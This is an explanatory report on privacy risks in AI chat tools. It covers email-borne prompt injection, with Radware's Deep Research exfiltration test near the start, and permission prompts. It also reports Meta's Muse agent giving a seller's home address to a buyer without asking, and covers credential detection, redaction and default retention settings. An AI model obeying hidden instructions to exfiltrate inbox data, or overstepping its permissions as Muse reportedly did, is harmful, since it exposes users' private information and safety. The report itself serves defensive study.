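A language model receives the user's request and the emails it has retrieved as one stretch of text, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions from material it is only meant to read. An attacker can exploit this by sending the user an email that contains instructions for the assistant, perhaps placed where the user won't see them. If the model follows them, it may look up private information and pass it on. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it also works through web pages and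 shared documents.

In 2025, researchers at the security firm Radware tested Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that investigates a question and can search a connected Gmail account. They emailed themselves a message with hidden instructions that could make the tool collect names and addresses from the inbox and send them to a web address the researchers controlled (Insurance Journal, 2025). A victim wouldn't have needed to click on anything. OpenAI told Radware it had fixed the flaw on 3 September 2025, and Radware found no evidence that attackers had used it.

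The data left through a web address, so read-only access to Gmail wouldn't have stopped the leak, and neither would a rule that ChatGPT must ask before sending mail. To prevent this kind of leak, the provider also has to control which web addresses the assistant can contact after it has read private material. But the assistant then can't freely look things up while it works on someone's mail. OpenAI says some connected sources now restrict access to the web. Where they don't, ChatGPT may use details from a conversation to write a web search, which sends some of those details outside even without an attack.

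Criminals have started to try the technique. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and their AI assistant. This shows that attackers think the technique is worth trying, but it doesn't show that any assistant followed the hidden instructions.

### Which limits hold?

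Providers can enforce a limit with ordinary code, which applies the same rule every time, or have a model judge each action, which is more flexible but less reliable. Anthropic, for instance, offers an Auto mode in which Claude acts without asking unless an automated check flags the action, and warns that the check "can miss risky actions".

Yan (2026) measured a related weakness in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* A model sorted 120 software tools by what they could do, such as deleting things or spending money, so that a user could forbid a whole category. When a category was forbidden, 14% of the tools that belonged in it were still allowed. Many of the tools were deliberately ambiguous, so the rate for everyday tools may be lower. None had misleading descriptions, which could raise the rate.

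Settings can also be less strict than their names suggest. Michael and Roesner set one of Claude's tools to "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking. A draft does no harm until someone sends it, but a user who chose that setting reasonably expects Claude to ask first.

The strongest protection is therefore to limit the tool's permissions. A tool could start with read-only access and request permission to send only when the user first asks it to send something. Google already recommends that developers request permissions when they need them. Access could also expire after a day or at the end of a task. None of these sources measured how many leaks such limits prevent. The case for them is that a token carries only the permissions Google granted, so a thief or a hidden instruction can't use any others. Users would see the permission screen more often, and a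 daily task would stop whenever its access ran out.

Ines can get much of the benefit without any change by providers. Anthropic suggests that companies sharing one connector among staff give Claude its own Google account, which has access to nothing until someone shares a folder with it. Ines could do the same with mail by opening a second account, forwarding suppliers' invoices to it and connecting only that one. If the assistant then obeyed a hidden instruction, it could reveal the invoices but not customers' letters or password resets.

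### Do approval prompts turn into automatic clicks?

Critics argue that when an assistant asks before each action, people soon approve everything without reading. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described approving familiar prompts this way, especially when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in one session. In 31 reports, the prompt hadn't made clear what the action would do to the files. Because these are all reports of accidents, they can't show how often automatic approval ends badly.

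Yan tested the alternatives on 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group had to approve each action individually. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and left the rest for the participant to decide. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

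| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Model passes some, user decides the rest | 10.0 | 54% |
| User's own standing rules | 10.9 | 40% |

People in the first group were selective, allowing 94% of the actions the task needed and 40% of the ones it didn't. Among the unrequested actions, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post about being away. Still, a session took about 11 minutes and involved no real accounts, so the experiment can't show how carefully people would read prompts after seeing hundreds of them.

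Surprisingly, the standing rules did worst. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the assistant still prompted them for most decisions, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They had fewer prompts than the first group but approved more, so fatigue from the number of prompts can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that the assistant was already under control.

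Part of the gap exists because ten of the 35 people in this group chose "never" for private information, so only the less cautious ones saw prompts about it. But even counting all 35, the assistant was allowed to read private messages in 19 cases (54%), compared with 12 of 34 (35%) in the group that approved everything. Yan also added some participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable.

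The results support asking the user less often rather than dropping prompts, though the critics are right to object to asking about everything. In the second group, the model allowed eight harmless actions and correctly sent all seven unrequested ones to the user. That nearly halved the prompts, and the share blocked was only slightly lower. A "never" rule doesn't depend on the user's attention, but it also blocks the occasional action she wants. Ines could reasonably forbid her assistant to send anything, let it read invoices freely, and have it ask about the few remaining actions.

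A prompt also has to cover the decision that matters. In September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new agent Muse handle a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, reports that Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer Robb's home address and wrote "yep I'm here!" when the man arrived with his wife and daughter. Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale.

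Robb had entered the address as the pickup location, but says he never gave Muse permission to share it. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), a standing setting let Muse answer messages, and Robb expected it to ask again before anyone visited. Meta was still investigating whether Muse had exceeded its permissions when Sood (2026) wrote *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*. Whatever Meta finds, permission to answer "is this still available?" shouldn't include permission to share a home address. Muse should have asked Robb first, in a separate prompt showing the address and the buyer's name, which he could have read in a few seconds.

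## Can the tool stop a secret before it is sent?

If the chat page had recognised the password in the configuration file Ines pasted, it could have held the message back when she pressed Enter and offered to remove the password. Programs that search text for credentials already exist, mostly for checking programmers' code. They combine several methods, each of which misses certain kinds of credentials.

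### Patterns and checksums

The simplest method is to look for text in a fixed format. One common kind of Amazon cloud key, for example, has an ID that starts with `AKIA`, followed by 16 capital letters or digits. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, changed the format of its keys to make them easier to recognise.

A strict pattern like this rarely flags ordinary text, but it finds only the formats someone has written a rule for. Ines made up her password, so it has no set format. A looser rule could flag whatever follows `password =`, which would catch hers along with every sample password in an instruction manual. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) describes a scanner that raised ten alarms, all false, on 292,527 lines of code from four projects. Six came from a template showing where to put the user name and password in a database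 address, and three were sample passwords in documentation.

Card numbers have a built-in checksum, which lets software reject most other long numbers. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total for a valid card number is a multiple of 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number programmers use for testing, the doubled digits add up to 22 and the others to 8, for a total of 30.

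About one in ten numbers that aren't card numbers also passes the checksum. If Ines's export contained 600 sixteen-digit order numbers, around 60 could look like valid cards. Passwords have no checksum, so this test can't detect them.

### Measuring randomness

Keys that software generates look random, so a scanner can also search for random-looking text. It uses the entropy formula from the section on generated passwords, except that *p* is now each character's share of the string itself:

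H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A string that repeats one character scores 0. In `maple-tram-62`, three characters (m, a and the hyphen) appear twice and seven appear once, out of 13 in total:

H = 3 × (2/13) × log₂(13/2) + 7 × (1/13) × log₂ 13 ≈ 3.24 bits per character

A random 40-character key typically scores about 4.8, so a scanner might flag anything above 4.5. Ines's password can't reach that, because a 13-character string scores at most log₂ 13, or 3.70. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, because a scanner sensitive enough to flag the password would also flag her server's address, `db.example.com`, which scores 3.38.

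Plenty of harmless text also looks random, such as the long IDs in web addresses. The tenth false alarm in the test above was a list of the characters allowed in web addresses. Each character appears once, so the list gets the highest possible score for its length, even though it comes from a public standard.

### Small models that read the context

A language model, like a person, can recognise Ines's password from the word in front of it. In April, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a small model that marks eight kinds of private information in a text, one of which covers passwords and keys. It can run on a laptop or in a web browser, so it can check the text without sending it off the user's device.

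OpenAI tested the model on short, artificial English examples. It found 71% of the secrets when a clue came just before them, 42% when the clue came after, and 36% with no clue. Nearly everything it marked as a secret was one. On real program code, it found 96.5% of the secret text, but a quarter of what it marked was harmless. OpenAI warns that it can miss keys in unfamiliar formats and wrongly mark placeholders and sample passwords.

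Other tools use patterns to find possible secrets and a model to check them. *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that checks bug reports while programmers write them. It applies 761 patterns, then uses a model to classify each match as a real secret or not, based on the surrounding text. *SecretSifter* (2026) compares a new scanner for web traffic with existing ones, using real secrets from working websites. SecretFinder, an existing scanner, raised 1,402 false alarms, while the new one raised 24.

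| Detector | Tested on | Alarms that were right | Secrets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| IssueGuard's patterns alone | bug reports | 7% | 100% |
| IssueGuard's patterns and model | bug reports | 92% | 93% |
| IssueGuard's patterns and model | 178 real projects | 51% | 87% |
| Privacy Filter | program code | 75% | 96.5% |
| SecretFinder | web traffic | 4% | 32% |
| SecretSifter | web traffic | 87% | about 80% |

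The 100% in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because the test data contained only strings that the patterns had found. The third row shows how far accuracy can fall outside a tool's own test data. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, 2025) reports better results from a larger model that can still run locally, but again on a benchmark of program code. None of these tests used chats, where a password may appear in the middle of an ordinary sentence.

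### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time if credentials are rare. Take 100,000 chats of which 250 contain a credential, roughly the rate in the shared chats. Suppose the detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

250 × 0.95 ≈ 238 correct alarms

99,750 × 0.01 ≈ 998 false alarms

238 ÷ (238 + 998) ≈ 19%

Just under one in five alarms flags a real credential. Catching every credential would raise that share to 20%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 70%. Developers who want people to trust the warnings should therefore reduce false alarms first.

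The number of false alarms also depends on whether the 1% applies to chats or to messages. If each harmless message has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, 9.6% of ten-message chats without a credential get at least one false alarm.

| False-alarm rate | Chats wrongly flagged | Flagged chats that contain a credential |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of chats | 100 | 70% |
| 1% of chats | 998 | 19% |
| 1% of messages, ten per chat | about 9,540 | 2.4% |

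The numbers are less alarming for one person. At the false-warning rate of 1% per chat, someone with 400 chats would get about four false warnings and one correct one. That seems worthwhile, since dismissing a false warning takes a few seconds and a stolen database password could expose hundreds of customers.

This calculation assumes the detector looks only for credentials. In the WildChat study, a detector that also flagged names found something in more than 70% of the chats. A tool that interrupted the user each time would be too disruptive to use. A better design could underline names and addresses, and block a message only when it contains a likely password, key or card number.

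### Taking the secret out and putting it back

Once the software has found a secret, it can replace it with a placeholder and restore it in the answer. For Ines, this would work as follows:

1. Software on her laptop finds the password and replaces it with `[SECRET_1]`.
2. It saves the password and its placeholder in a table that stays on the laptop.
3. The chat tool receives the file with the placeholder in it.
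4. The model corrects the port number and returns the file, including the line `password = [SECRET_1]`.
5. The software looks up the placeholder and puts the password back in the version on Ines's screen.

She can copy the corrected file straight to her server, while the provider's copy of the chat never contains the password.

The model has to return the placeholder unchanged. If the model changes it, the system in *PromptGraph* (2026) leaves the changed placeholder in the text rather than filling in a value that might be wrong. Ines would then have to fix that line herself. Filling in a value would be worse, because the software might put the password somewhere she didn't expect, such as the text of an email.

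The software also has to replace values in the right order. *Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that contains both the age 15 and the year 2015. The tool replaces longer values first so that it doesn't turn the year into `20[AGE1]`.

When the model needs some of a detail's meaning, the tool can replace the detail with a more general description. It might change "Yonkers, NY" to "a city in NY", which is still enough for restaurant suggestions. But *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) found that generalising didn't control how much identifying information got through, so this method is a poor choice for anything that must stay secret.

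### When redaction spoils the answer

Replacing a password with a placeholder rarely does any harm, but it can hide the fault the user is asking about. Some programs ignore everything after a `#` in their configuration files, so if Ines's password were `maple#62`, the program might read only `maple`. A fake password with the same punctuation would keep the fault visible.

Personal details are harder to remove without making the answer worse. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) took 384 prompts that each contained five sensitive statements and removed the statements one at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each version, and another model scored the answers.

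Removing relationship details from practical tasks lowered the score by 14.25 points on average, more than most other removals. That makes sense for a task like a wedding seating plan, which is hard to do well without knowing who is divorced from whom. Removing health details from practical tasks made almost no difference (+0.19), apparently because the model could do the tasks without them.

But replacing those health details with invented ones scored 14.04 points worse than leaving them out. The model treated the invented details as true and solved the wrong problem. If a user asks for a week of meals and the software changes a nut allergy to a milk allergy, the plan could be dangerous. Inventing details worked slightly better than leaving them out when the user wanted a personal, sympathetic conversation.

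A model assigned these scores, rather than the people who wrote the prompts. The study also split 384 prompts across many combinations of task and topic, so some averages may rest on only a few examples. But the finding about false details is plausible, and it is a good reason for tools not to invent medical facts automatically.

Redaction can also leave too much in. The message "my husband is the mayor of a small town that flooded last spring, and he has started drinking again" contains no name for software to remove, but most people in the town would know who he is. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that removing words therefore gives users a false sense of safety. The objection is much weaker for credentials, because once the password is removed, a reader can't work it out from the rest of Ines's file.

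### What happened when people tried these tools

Zhou and colleagues tested Rescriber, a browser extension that highlights personal details in a ChatGPT prompt and offers to replace or generalise them. Twelve people used two versions, on a prepared example and a prompt of their own. One version ran on GPT-4o and the other on Llama 3 8B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer. Participants were satisfied with ChatGPT's answer in 84% of their attempts.

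In a separate test on 240 pieces of text, the small model found 63% of the personal details, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. Participants removed an average of 4.1 details when they used the small model, compared with 8.0 when they used GPT-4o. Yet they rated the two versions almost equally. Twelve people are too few to rule out a real difference in their opinions, but users may not notice what a detector misses. One participant who did notice a miss said that the tool immediately lost all credibility with him.

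Answers got worse when participants redacted a table for data analysis, because the model had trouble interpreting so many placeholders. All 12 participants had said beforehand that they were worried about privacy, so they were probably more willing than most people to review highlighted words.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) avoided that problem by not telling participants it was about privacy. Ten computer science students did tasks such as writing emails and summarising text in an imitation of ChatGPT. In the second of two sessions, a panel appeared when they tried to send a message with details such as names or phone numbers. The panel let them remove each detail, generalise it, replace it with a fake one, or send the message anyway.

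Without the panel, the students concentrated on the task and showed little concern for privacy. With it, they protected more information, sometimes by editing the text themselves. However, they always worked without the panel first, so some of the change could be due to practice. The students also worked with data supplied in the tasks, and they may treat a stranger's phone number differently from their own.

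In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) ran a larger experiment with 188 people. A chatbot interviewed them about using AI in job interviews, a topic that some might find embarrassing. Afterwards, one group could edit their answers freely, a second could edit with suggestions from an AI that marked identifying details, and a third couldn't edit at all. The suggestions significantly reduced the amount of identifying information, with no significant loss in answer quality. People who edited without suggestions sometimes added new personal details.

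This suggests that an "edit" button alone isn't enough and that people need to see which words are risky. But people edited after the interview, when the chatbot had already received everything, so the result applies more directly to checking a chat before sharing it than to checking a message before sending it.

Only the IssueGuard trial dealt mainly with credentials. Fifty people who work in software each submitted ten bug reports, five with the extension and five without. They were told to look for secrets, yet 66% missed at least one when working without the extension. Rahman and colleagues report that the extension flagged the secrets people had overlooked, but they don't say how many were still submitted when it was on. Some participants also had ties to the research team, so their enthusiastic ratings should be treated with some caution. The 66% is the more useful result because it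 shows that people who handle keys for a living can miss them even when told to look.

### Do people stop noticing warnings?

People tend to respond less to a signal they have seen many times, which psychologists call habituation. Users who heed a warning in its first week may click through it automatically by the third month, especially if most of the earlier warnings were false alarms.

None of these trials could measure whether warnings keep working over time. The students had two sessions of about an hour each, and the software workers wrote ten reports. *Beyond PII* (2025) calls for longer studies of how people react to such warnings in everyday use, and recommends building the protection into the chat tool so people don't have to install anything. Until someone runs such a study, any claim that warnings will keep working for years, or that people will soon ignore them, is a guess.

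*AI Watchdog* (2026) provides some evidence about timing and effort from a different kind of warning, about chatbots that try to manipulate the user's decisions. Some participants got a briefing beforehand, and others got warnings during the conversation. Half of each group had to write a response before they could continue. Only the warnings during the conversation that required no writing had a significant effect compared with no warning.

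The experiment doesn't support the idea that a warning works better if it requires more effort from the user. But it doesn't prove that the other versions are useless, and people may react differently to a warning about their own password.

The tool can also keep users from tiring of its warnings. It can show the exact text it has found, so the user can judge it at a glance, and offer to replace the secret with one click. If Ines marks a string as harmless, the tool can stop asking about it. A warning that appears once in 80 chats, as in the example with the 1% rate per chat, gives her far fewer chances to form a habit of dismissing it than one that appears every morning.

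### On the device or on the server?

A check on the provider's server can find Ines's password only after the provider, and any company that handled the message on the way, has received it. The server can still keep the password out of the stored chat and away from the model, which protects it from reviewers and anyone who later steals the chat, but not from a thief who copies requests as they arrive, as one did in the Dragos test.

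A check on the user's device can stop the password before it is sent. McDaniel recommends this for companies, though his employer sells software that does it. Checking for patterns takes so little computing power that an ordinary web page can do it when the user presses Enter, but running a model takes more. Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters. At two bytes each, that is a download of about 3 GB, too much for someone who only wants to ask a quick question. Rescriber's small model took an average of 3.4 seconds to check a text on a laptop with Apple's M2 chip.

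A tool that warns users before they press Enter may already have sent their text off the device. Rescriber's better version sent the whole prompt to OpenAI's servers to find out what to redact. IssueGuard sends a draft bug report to a separate program for checking whenever the writer pauses. If that program runs on someone else's server, it receives any secret in the draft, even if the writer deletes it a second later. IssueGuard's developers say the program can run locally instead.

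An extension that warns users about secrets in their chats must be able to read those chats, and a dishonest developer could misuse that access. Urban VPN, which offered such warnings, secretly copied people's chats. A check built into the chat page is safer in this respect, because the page already has access to the text.

Employers can't easily confirm that local checking is working on every laptop. A company might reasonably combine patterns in the browser, which stop obvious keys, with a slower check on the server for secrets the patterns miss.

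### How GitHub stops keys

GitHub has dealt with a similar problem for years. Programmers sometimes leave a key in the code they upload, or "push", to a project's repository on GitHub. If the repository is public, anyone can read the key within seconds.

In April 2022, GitHub began offering push protection, which scans code as it arrives and refuses the upload if it finds a key. GitHub's server has already received the key by then, but the block keeps it out of the repository, where other people could read it. Push protection uses only patterns that rarely raise false alarms, and started with 69 of them. A programmer who thinks an alarm is wrong can give a reason and upload the code anyway.

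GitHub's push protection was at first a paid feature that organisations had to switch on. Customers used it to prevent 17,000 potential leaks in roughly the first year, according to *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023). In *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024), GitHub announced that push protection would be on by default for uploads to all public repositories. About a year later, GitHub reported that the default had blocked millions of secrets.

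It's unclear how much of the jump from thousands to millions came from the default, because public repositories have far more users than the paid product did and GitHub had also added detection patterns. But a feature that users had to find and switch on could hardly have reached so many people.

GitHub still counted more than 39 million leaked secrets in 2024. It also cites a 2023 comparison of scanning tools by researchers at North Carolina State University. GitHub's scanner was the most precise, but a quarter of its alarms were false. The next best tool was right 46% of the time when it raised an alarm.

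Chat tools could copy the main idea by interrupting people only for patterns that nearly always match a real secret and letting them override the block. This would catch many API keys but not Ines's password. People send chat messages much more often than programmers push code, so the same false-alarm rate would be more annoying in a chat.

### Cancelling a leaked key automatically

When GitHub finds a key in a public repository, it can report the key to the company that issued it. Hundreds of issuers take part, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, and GitHub is still adding more. GitHub's *Secret scanning coverage updates* (2026) announced in August that Lovable Labs had joined.

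The issuer decides what to do with the key. According to GitHub, SendGrid, which sends email for other businesses, either suspends the key or has its fraud team look at it first, depending on what the key can do. Suspending a key protects its owner even if they are asleep when it leaks, but a shop's customers might then get no order confirmations until someone notices.

GitHub can also check whether some kinds of key still work. *GitHub Adds 37 New Secret Detectors in March* reports that GitHub added these checks for keys from several more issuers in 2026, so that owners can deal with working keys first.

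This system would suit public share links well, since a key on a public page is exposed just as it is in a public repository. But reporting a key from a private chat would tell the issuer that its customer uses that chat tool, which the user may not want. The chat provider could ask the user first, with a button that reports the key and requests a new one.

Cancelling an exposed key is easier when the chat provider issued it. If someone pastes an OpenAI API key into ChatGPT, OpenAI could offer to cancel it without telling any other company. Nobody can do this for Ines's database password, because she chose it herself and only she can change it.

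### What chat tools do in late 2026

Among major chat products, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which people use mainly at work, has the closest equivalent to GitHub's block. An employer's administrator can set a rule that stops Copilot from answering prompts that contain sensitive data, such as card, passport or social security numbers. Microsoft includes the feature for all users of Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, but it does nothing until an administrator creates a rule.

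The rule covers only text that people type or paste into the prompt. Microsoft warns that the rule doesn't scan uploaded files, so it wouldn't stop an employee from attaching a file of card numbers. Administrators can define their own types of sensitive data, so they could presumably add the format of their company's keys.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a detector that could run in the browser. In its announcement, OpenAI offers the model to developers and says it uses a version in its own privacy work, but doesn't mention adding a warning to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode wouldn't stop Ines from pasting her password into a chat. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes it as a defence against hidden instructions that try to send data out of a chat.

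Programmers have more choice. Since March 2026, AI coding agents have been able to use GitHub's scanner to check their changes for keys before uploading them. Other people can install an extension such as SecureIntent, which checks pasted text on the device and warns about passwords and keys. The Chrome Web Store's *SecureIntent* page listed 214 users. Ines wasn't worried about pasting secrets, and an optional extension mostly reaches people who already are.

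The model might also detect the password and mention it in its answer. This comes too late to stop the disclosure, but "your file contained a password, so you should change it" is the advice Ines needed that evening. A false alarm would add an unnecessary sentence to the answer rather than block her message. Nobody seems to have measured how often chat tools warn people about passwords they paste in. A researcher could find out in an afternoon by pasting a hundred fake configuration files into each tool and counting the warnings.

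## Which settings should be the default, and what would they cost?

Ines has never opened her chat tool's settings page, so the provider has decided how long to keep the configuration file and whether to train on it. In late 2026, most of the big consumer tools train on chats unless the user opts out, and keep them for 18 months or longer. Stricter defaults would protect people who never think about settings, but users would lose some convenience and providers would lose some data.

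### Default settings in late 2026

The table shows the default settings for an adult's personal account, as the companies described them in the second half of 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described in | Oct–Nov | July–Oct | July–Nov | August |
| Trains on chats | yes | yes | user must choose | yes, except in six countries |
| Keeps saved chats | until deleted | 18 months | until deleted | 18 months |
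| Memory | on | depends on eligibility | on, without sensitive topics | on where available |
| Keeps temporary chats | up to 30 days | 72 hours | 30 days | – |

The entry for ChatGPT's memory comes from Popular Science. The others come from the companies, and several have exceptions. Even after a user turns training off, OpenAI may still train on sessions in its special-access programmes for cybersecurity work. Once human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. A Claude user who allows training also agrees to longer storage. Anthropic may then keep a copy of their chats, detached from their identity, for up to five years.

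Claude's training setting is unusual because Anthropic told existing users in 2025 that they had to choose whether to allow training by 8 October to keep using the product. Requiring a choice is neutral only if neither option is preselected, and King and colleagues still counted Anthropic among the companies that appeared to train by default.

ChatGPT users have to turn on a second login step themselves. According to OpenAI's *Managing multi-factor authentication (MFA)*, the administrator of a business workspace can't currently require members to use it. Gemini and Copilot users usually sign in with a Google or Microsoft account, so their protection depends on how they set up that account.

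### What do users consider acceptable?

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users, using short scenarios in which an organisation received their conversations. Seven details varied at random: the recipient, its location, the purpose, which chats it received, whether the user was asked or told, whether the chats were anonymous, and whether personal details had been removed. For example, a hospital might use the chats to assess mental health, or an insurance company might use them to personalise adverts. Each person rated 30 scenarios on two scales from 0 to 100, giving 9,000 pairs of ratings.

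On average, people rated the sharing 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. The researchers were surprised that the recipient and the purpose made no detectable difference to these ratings, though three safeguards did make a difference.

| Change to the scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User not told, instead of asked in advance | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| User told, instead of asked in advance | −0.4 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
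| Chats not anonymous | −1.4 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Personal details left in | −2.0 | +2.3 |

These effects are small. With all three safeguards in place, the model's baseline scenario, in which a US hospital uses the chats to improve people's experience with AI, scored 41.4 for appropriateness, which is still on the disapproving side of the scale. Removing all three would lower the score by about 7.5 points.

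The study stresses consent, but in its results, telling people did almost as well as asking them, so it supports clear notice at least as directly as an opt-in. The scenarios also didn't specify whether the user had agreed when asked, and they were about sharing chats with an organisation, which isn't quite the same as a provider training its own model. The finding that location didn't matter needs checking, because the published appropriateness figures for China and the European Union are identical to those for two of the recipients, apparently through a copying error.

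Respondents also rated how willing they were to let a chatbot use their data in exchange for more personalised answers. Willingness averaged 62.9 out of 100 for chat history, 34.9 for search history and 16.6 for email. Offering a premium subscription worth $200 a month raised the figure for email only to 24.7. The researchers added these questions after registering their study plan, so the results are more exploratory than the rest.

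Individual answers varied widely, so any default will be wrong for a good number of people. The sample can't show exactly how many, because it had a larger share of men and graduates than the US population.

### How much difference does a default make?

People tend to keep the setting they start with. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled experiments on defaults in areas such as health, shopping and the environment. On average, people chose an option considerably more often when it was preselected, but the effect varied widely between studies and was sometimes absent. It tended to be larger when people saw the default as a recommendation or as something they already had.

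Many chat users may not take a provider's default as a recommendation. When asked whether their chats would stay private, respondents in the US survey tended to doubt it, with an average agreement of 40 out of 100. But users who distrust the provider still keep the default if they never open the settings page.

Data on chat tools show a similar pattern. Only 7% of the UK users surveyed by Malki and colleagues had opted out of training. If 7% would also opt in when training was off by default, a provider could train on the chats of 93% of its users with training on by default, and 7% with it off. The real gap would depend on how often and how persuasively the provider asked users to opt in. Some of the 93% who had not opted out surely don't mind their chats being used for training.

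The closest precedent for login protection is Google, which in 2021 began turning on a second login step for users whose accounts were already set up for it. Google later reported markedly fewer break-ins among those users. Microsoft has reported less account theft at organisations that use its "security defaults", a package of settings that includes a second login step. Neither company ran a randomised experiment, and organisations that use Microsoft's package may differ from the rest in other ways.

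Both cases should apply fairly well to chat accounts that thieves enter with a reused password, but less well to infostealers, which bypass the login. An organisation also has an administrator who can let a locked-out colleague back in, while Ines would have to wait for customer support.

### No training without consent

Under this default, a provider would train on a chat only after the user agreed. For Ines, the main benefit would be that fewer copies of her chat would exist and fewer people would read it. Human reviewers would no longer open it to improve the model, and if she used Claude, Anthropic would have no reason to keep a training copy for five years. The default would also prevent a later model from memorising her password, though that was already unlikely.

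A thief who got into the user's account could still read the password, and so could anyone with a share link to the chat. The company's staff could still open the chat to investigate abuse. Microsoft offers no way to opt out of human review in Copilot.

Asking first makes particular sense because users can't judge the risk themselves. Jennifer King of Stanford University, whose study of providers' policies was cited in the first section, told ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders know very little about what companies remove from chats before training. This secrecy also weakens consent, because users who agree don't really know what they are agreeing to.

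Providers would lose more data from some users than from others. Microsoft argues that varied conversations help its models understand regional languages and cultural references. The largest services would probably still have enough data. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, so if 7% contributed their conversations, that would be 28 million people. But those people wouldn't be typical users. People with embarrassing medical questions might be the least willing to contribute, and the model could then improve more slowly at answering such questions.

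A provider could reduce this loss by asking permission to use one conversation at a time. Someone who has just had a rash explained well might donate that chat but not the one about a divorce. OpenAI's thumbs-up button already works somewhat like this, but it would need to tell people that they are donating the whole conversation.

A company can run a chat service without training on everyone's chats, as Microsoft does with Copilot. Microsoft doesn't use chats for training in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam, though it offers Copilot in some of those markets. It hasn't published a comparison of the quality of Copilot's answers there and elsewhere, which would be the best available evidence of how much training on chats improves them.

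### Shorter retention

A thief who breaks into an account can't read deleted chats. Suppose Ines starts ten chats a week and 1 in 400 contains a credential, the rate in the shared chats that Mollaeefar and colleagues studied. The table shows what a thief would find in her account on an average day.

| Chats kept for | Chats in the account | Credentials, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1,560 | 3.9 |
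| 18 months | 780 | 2.0 |
| 3 months | 130 | 0.3 |
| 72 hours | about 4 | 0.01 |

Cutting retention from 18 months to three removes five sixths of the credentials. A thief who stays in the account for weeks would see more than the table shows, because he could also read new chats as Ines wrote them. Shorter retention also doesn't remove copies that someone made before the chats were deleted.

Deleting a chat should also delete the other copies of its data, but at present it often doesn't. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, uploaded files can be saved separately and remain after the chat is deleted. If Ines had attached her configuration file instead of pasting it, the password could remain in her file library after she deleted the conversation. ChatGPT and Claude also keep memories after the chats they came from are deleted. A default that deleted old chats but kept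 these files and memories would protect users much less than they expected.

Shorter retention would cause users to lose work. According to TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats*, when someone turns off Gemini's "Keep activity" setting, a conversation disappears unless they continue it within 72 hours. A person who starts planning a holiday on Friday evening and comes back on Tuesday has to begin again. Ines also couldn't use a deleted chat to find out which password she pasted, and an employer couldn't use one to establish whose records an employee uploaded.

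Safer defaults would take some features away from users only because of how a company has combined its settings. Turning off "Keep activity" in Gemini stops Google from training on future chats, unless the user sends feedback, but the user also loses chat history and most connected apps. Google lists Gmail, Calendar, Maps, Photos and YouTube among the apps that stop working with Gemini. ChatGPT users can turn off training and keep their history, so a provider doesn't have to tie the two together. Someone may keep the Gemini setting on just to use Maps, so Google can't tell from the setting alone whether a user wants their chats used for training.

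Three days is too short for a general default, and keeping everything until the user deletes it means keeping most chats forever. A better default might delete a chat a year after the user last opened it, send a reminder beforehand, and let the user mark any chat to keep. That would keep a chat with a half-finished holiday plan but still delete one with a forgotten configuration file. Nobody seems to have published data on how often people reopen old chats, which a provider would need to choose the period well.

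### Would short retention protect abusers?

Providers keep even temporary chats for a while to investigate misuse. A fraudster may spread the work over several weeks and many conversations, each of which looks harmless. If the provider deletes every chat after three days, its staff may never see the pattern.

The companies' storage periods for temporary chats differ by a factor of ten. Google stores them for 72 hours, while OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days and Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* gives 30 days as the default. Google's example shows that a large provider can run a mode with very short storage, but it doesn't show that the provider catches as many abusers as it would with a longer period.

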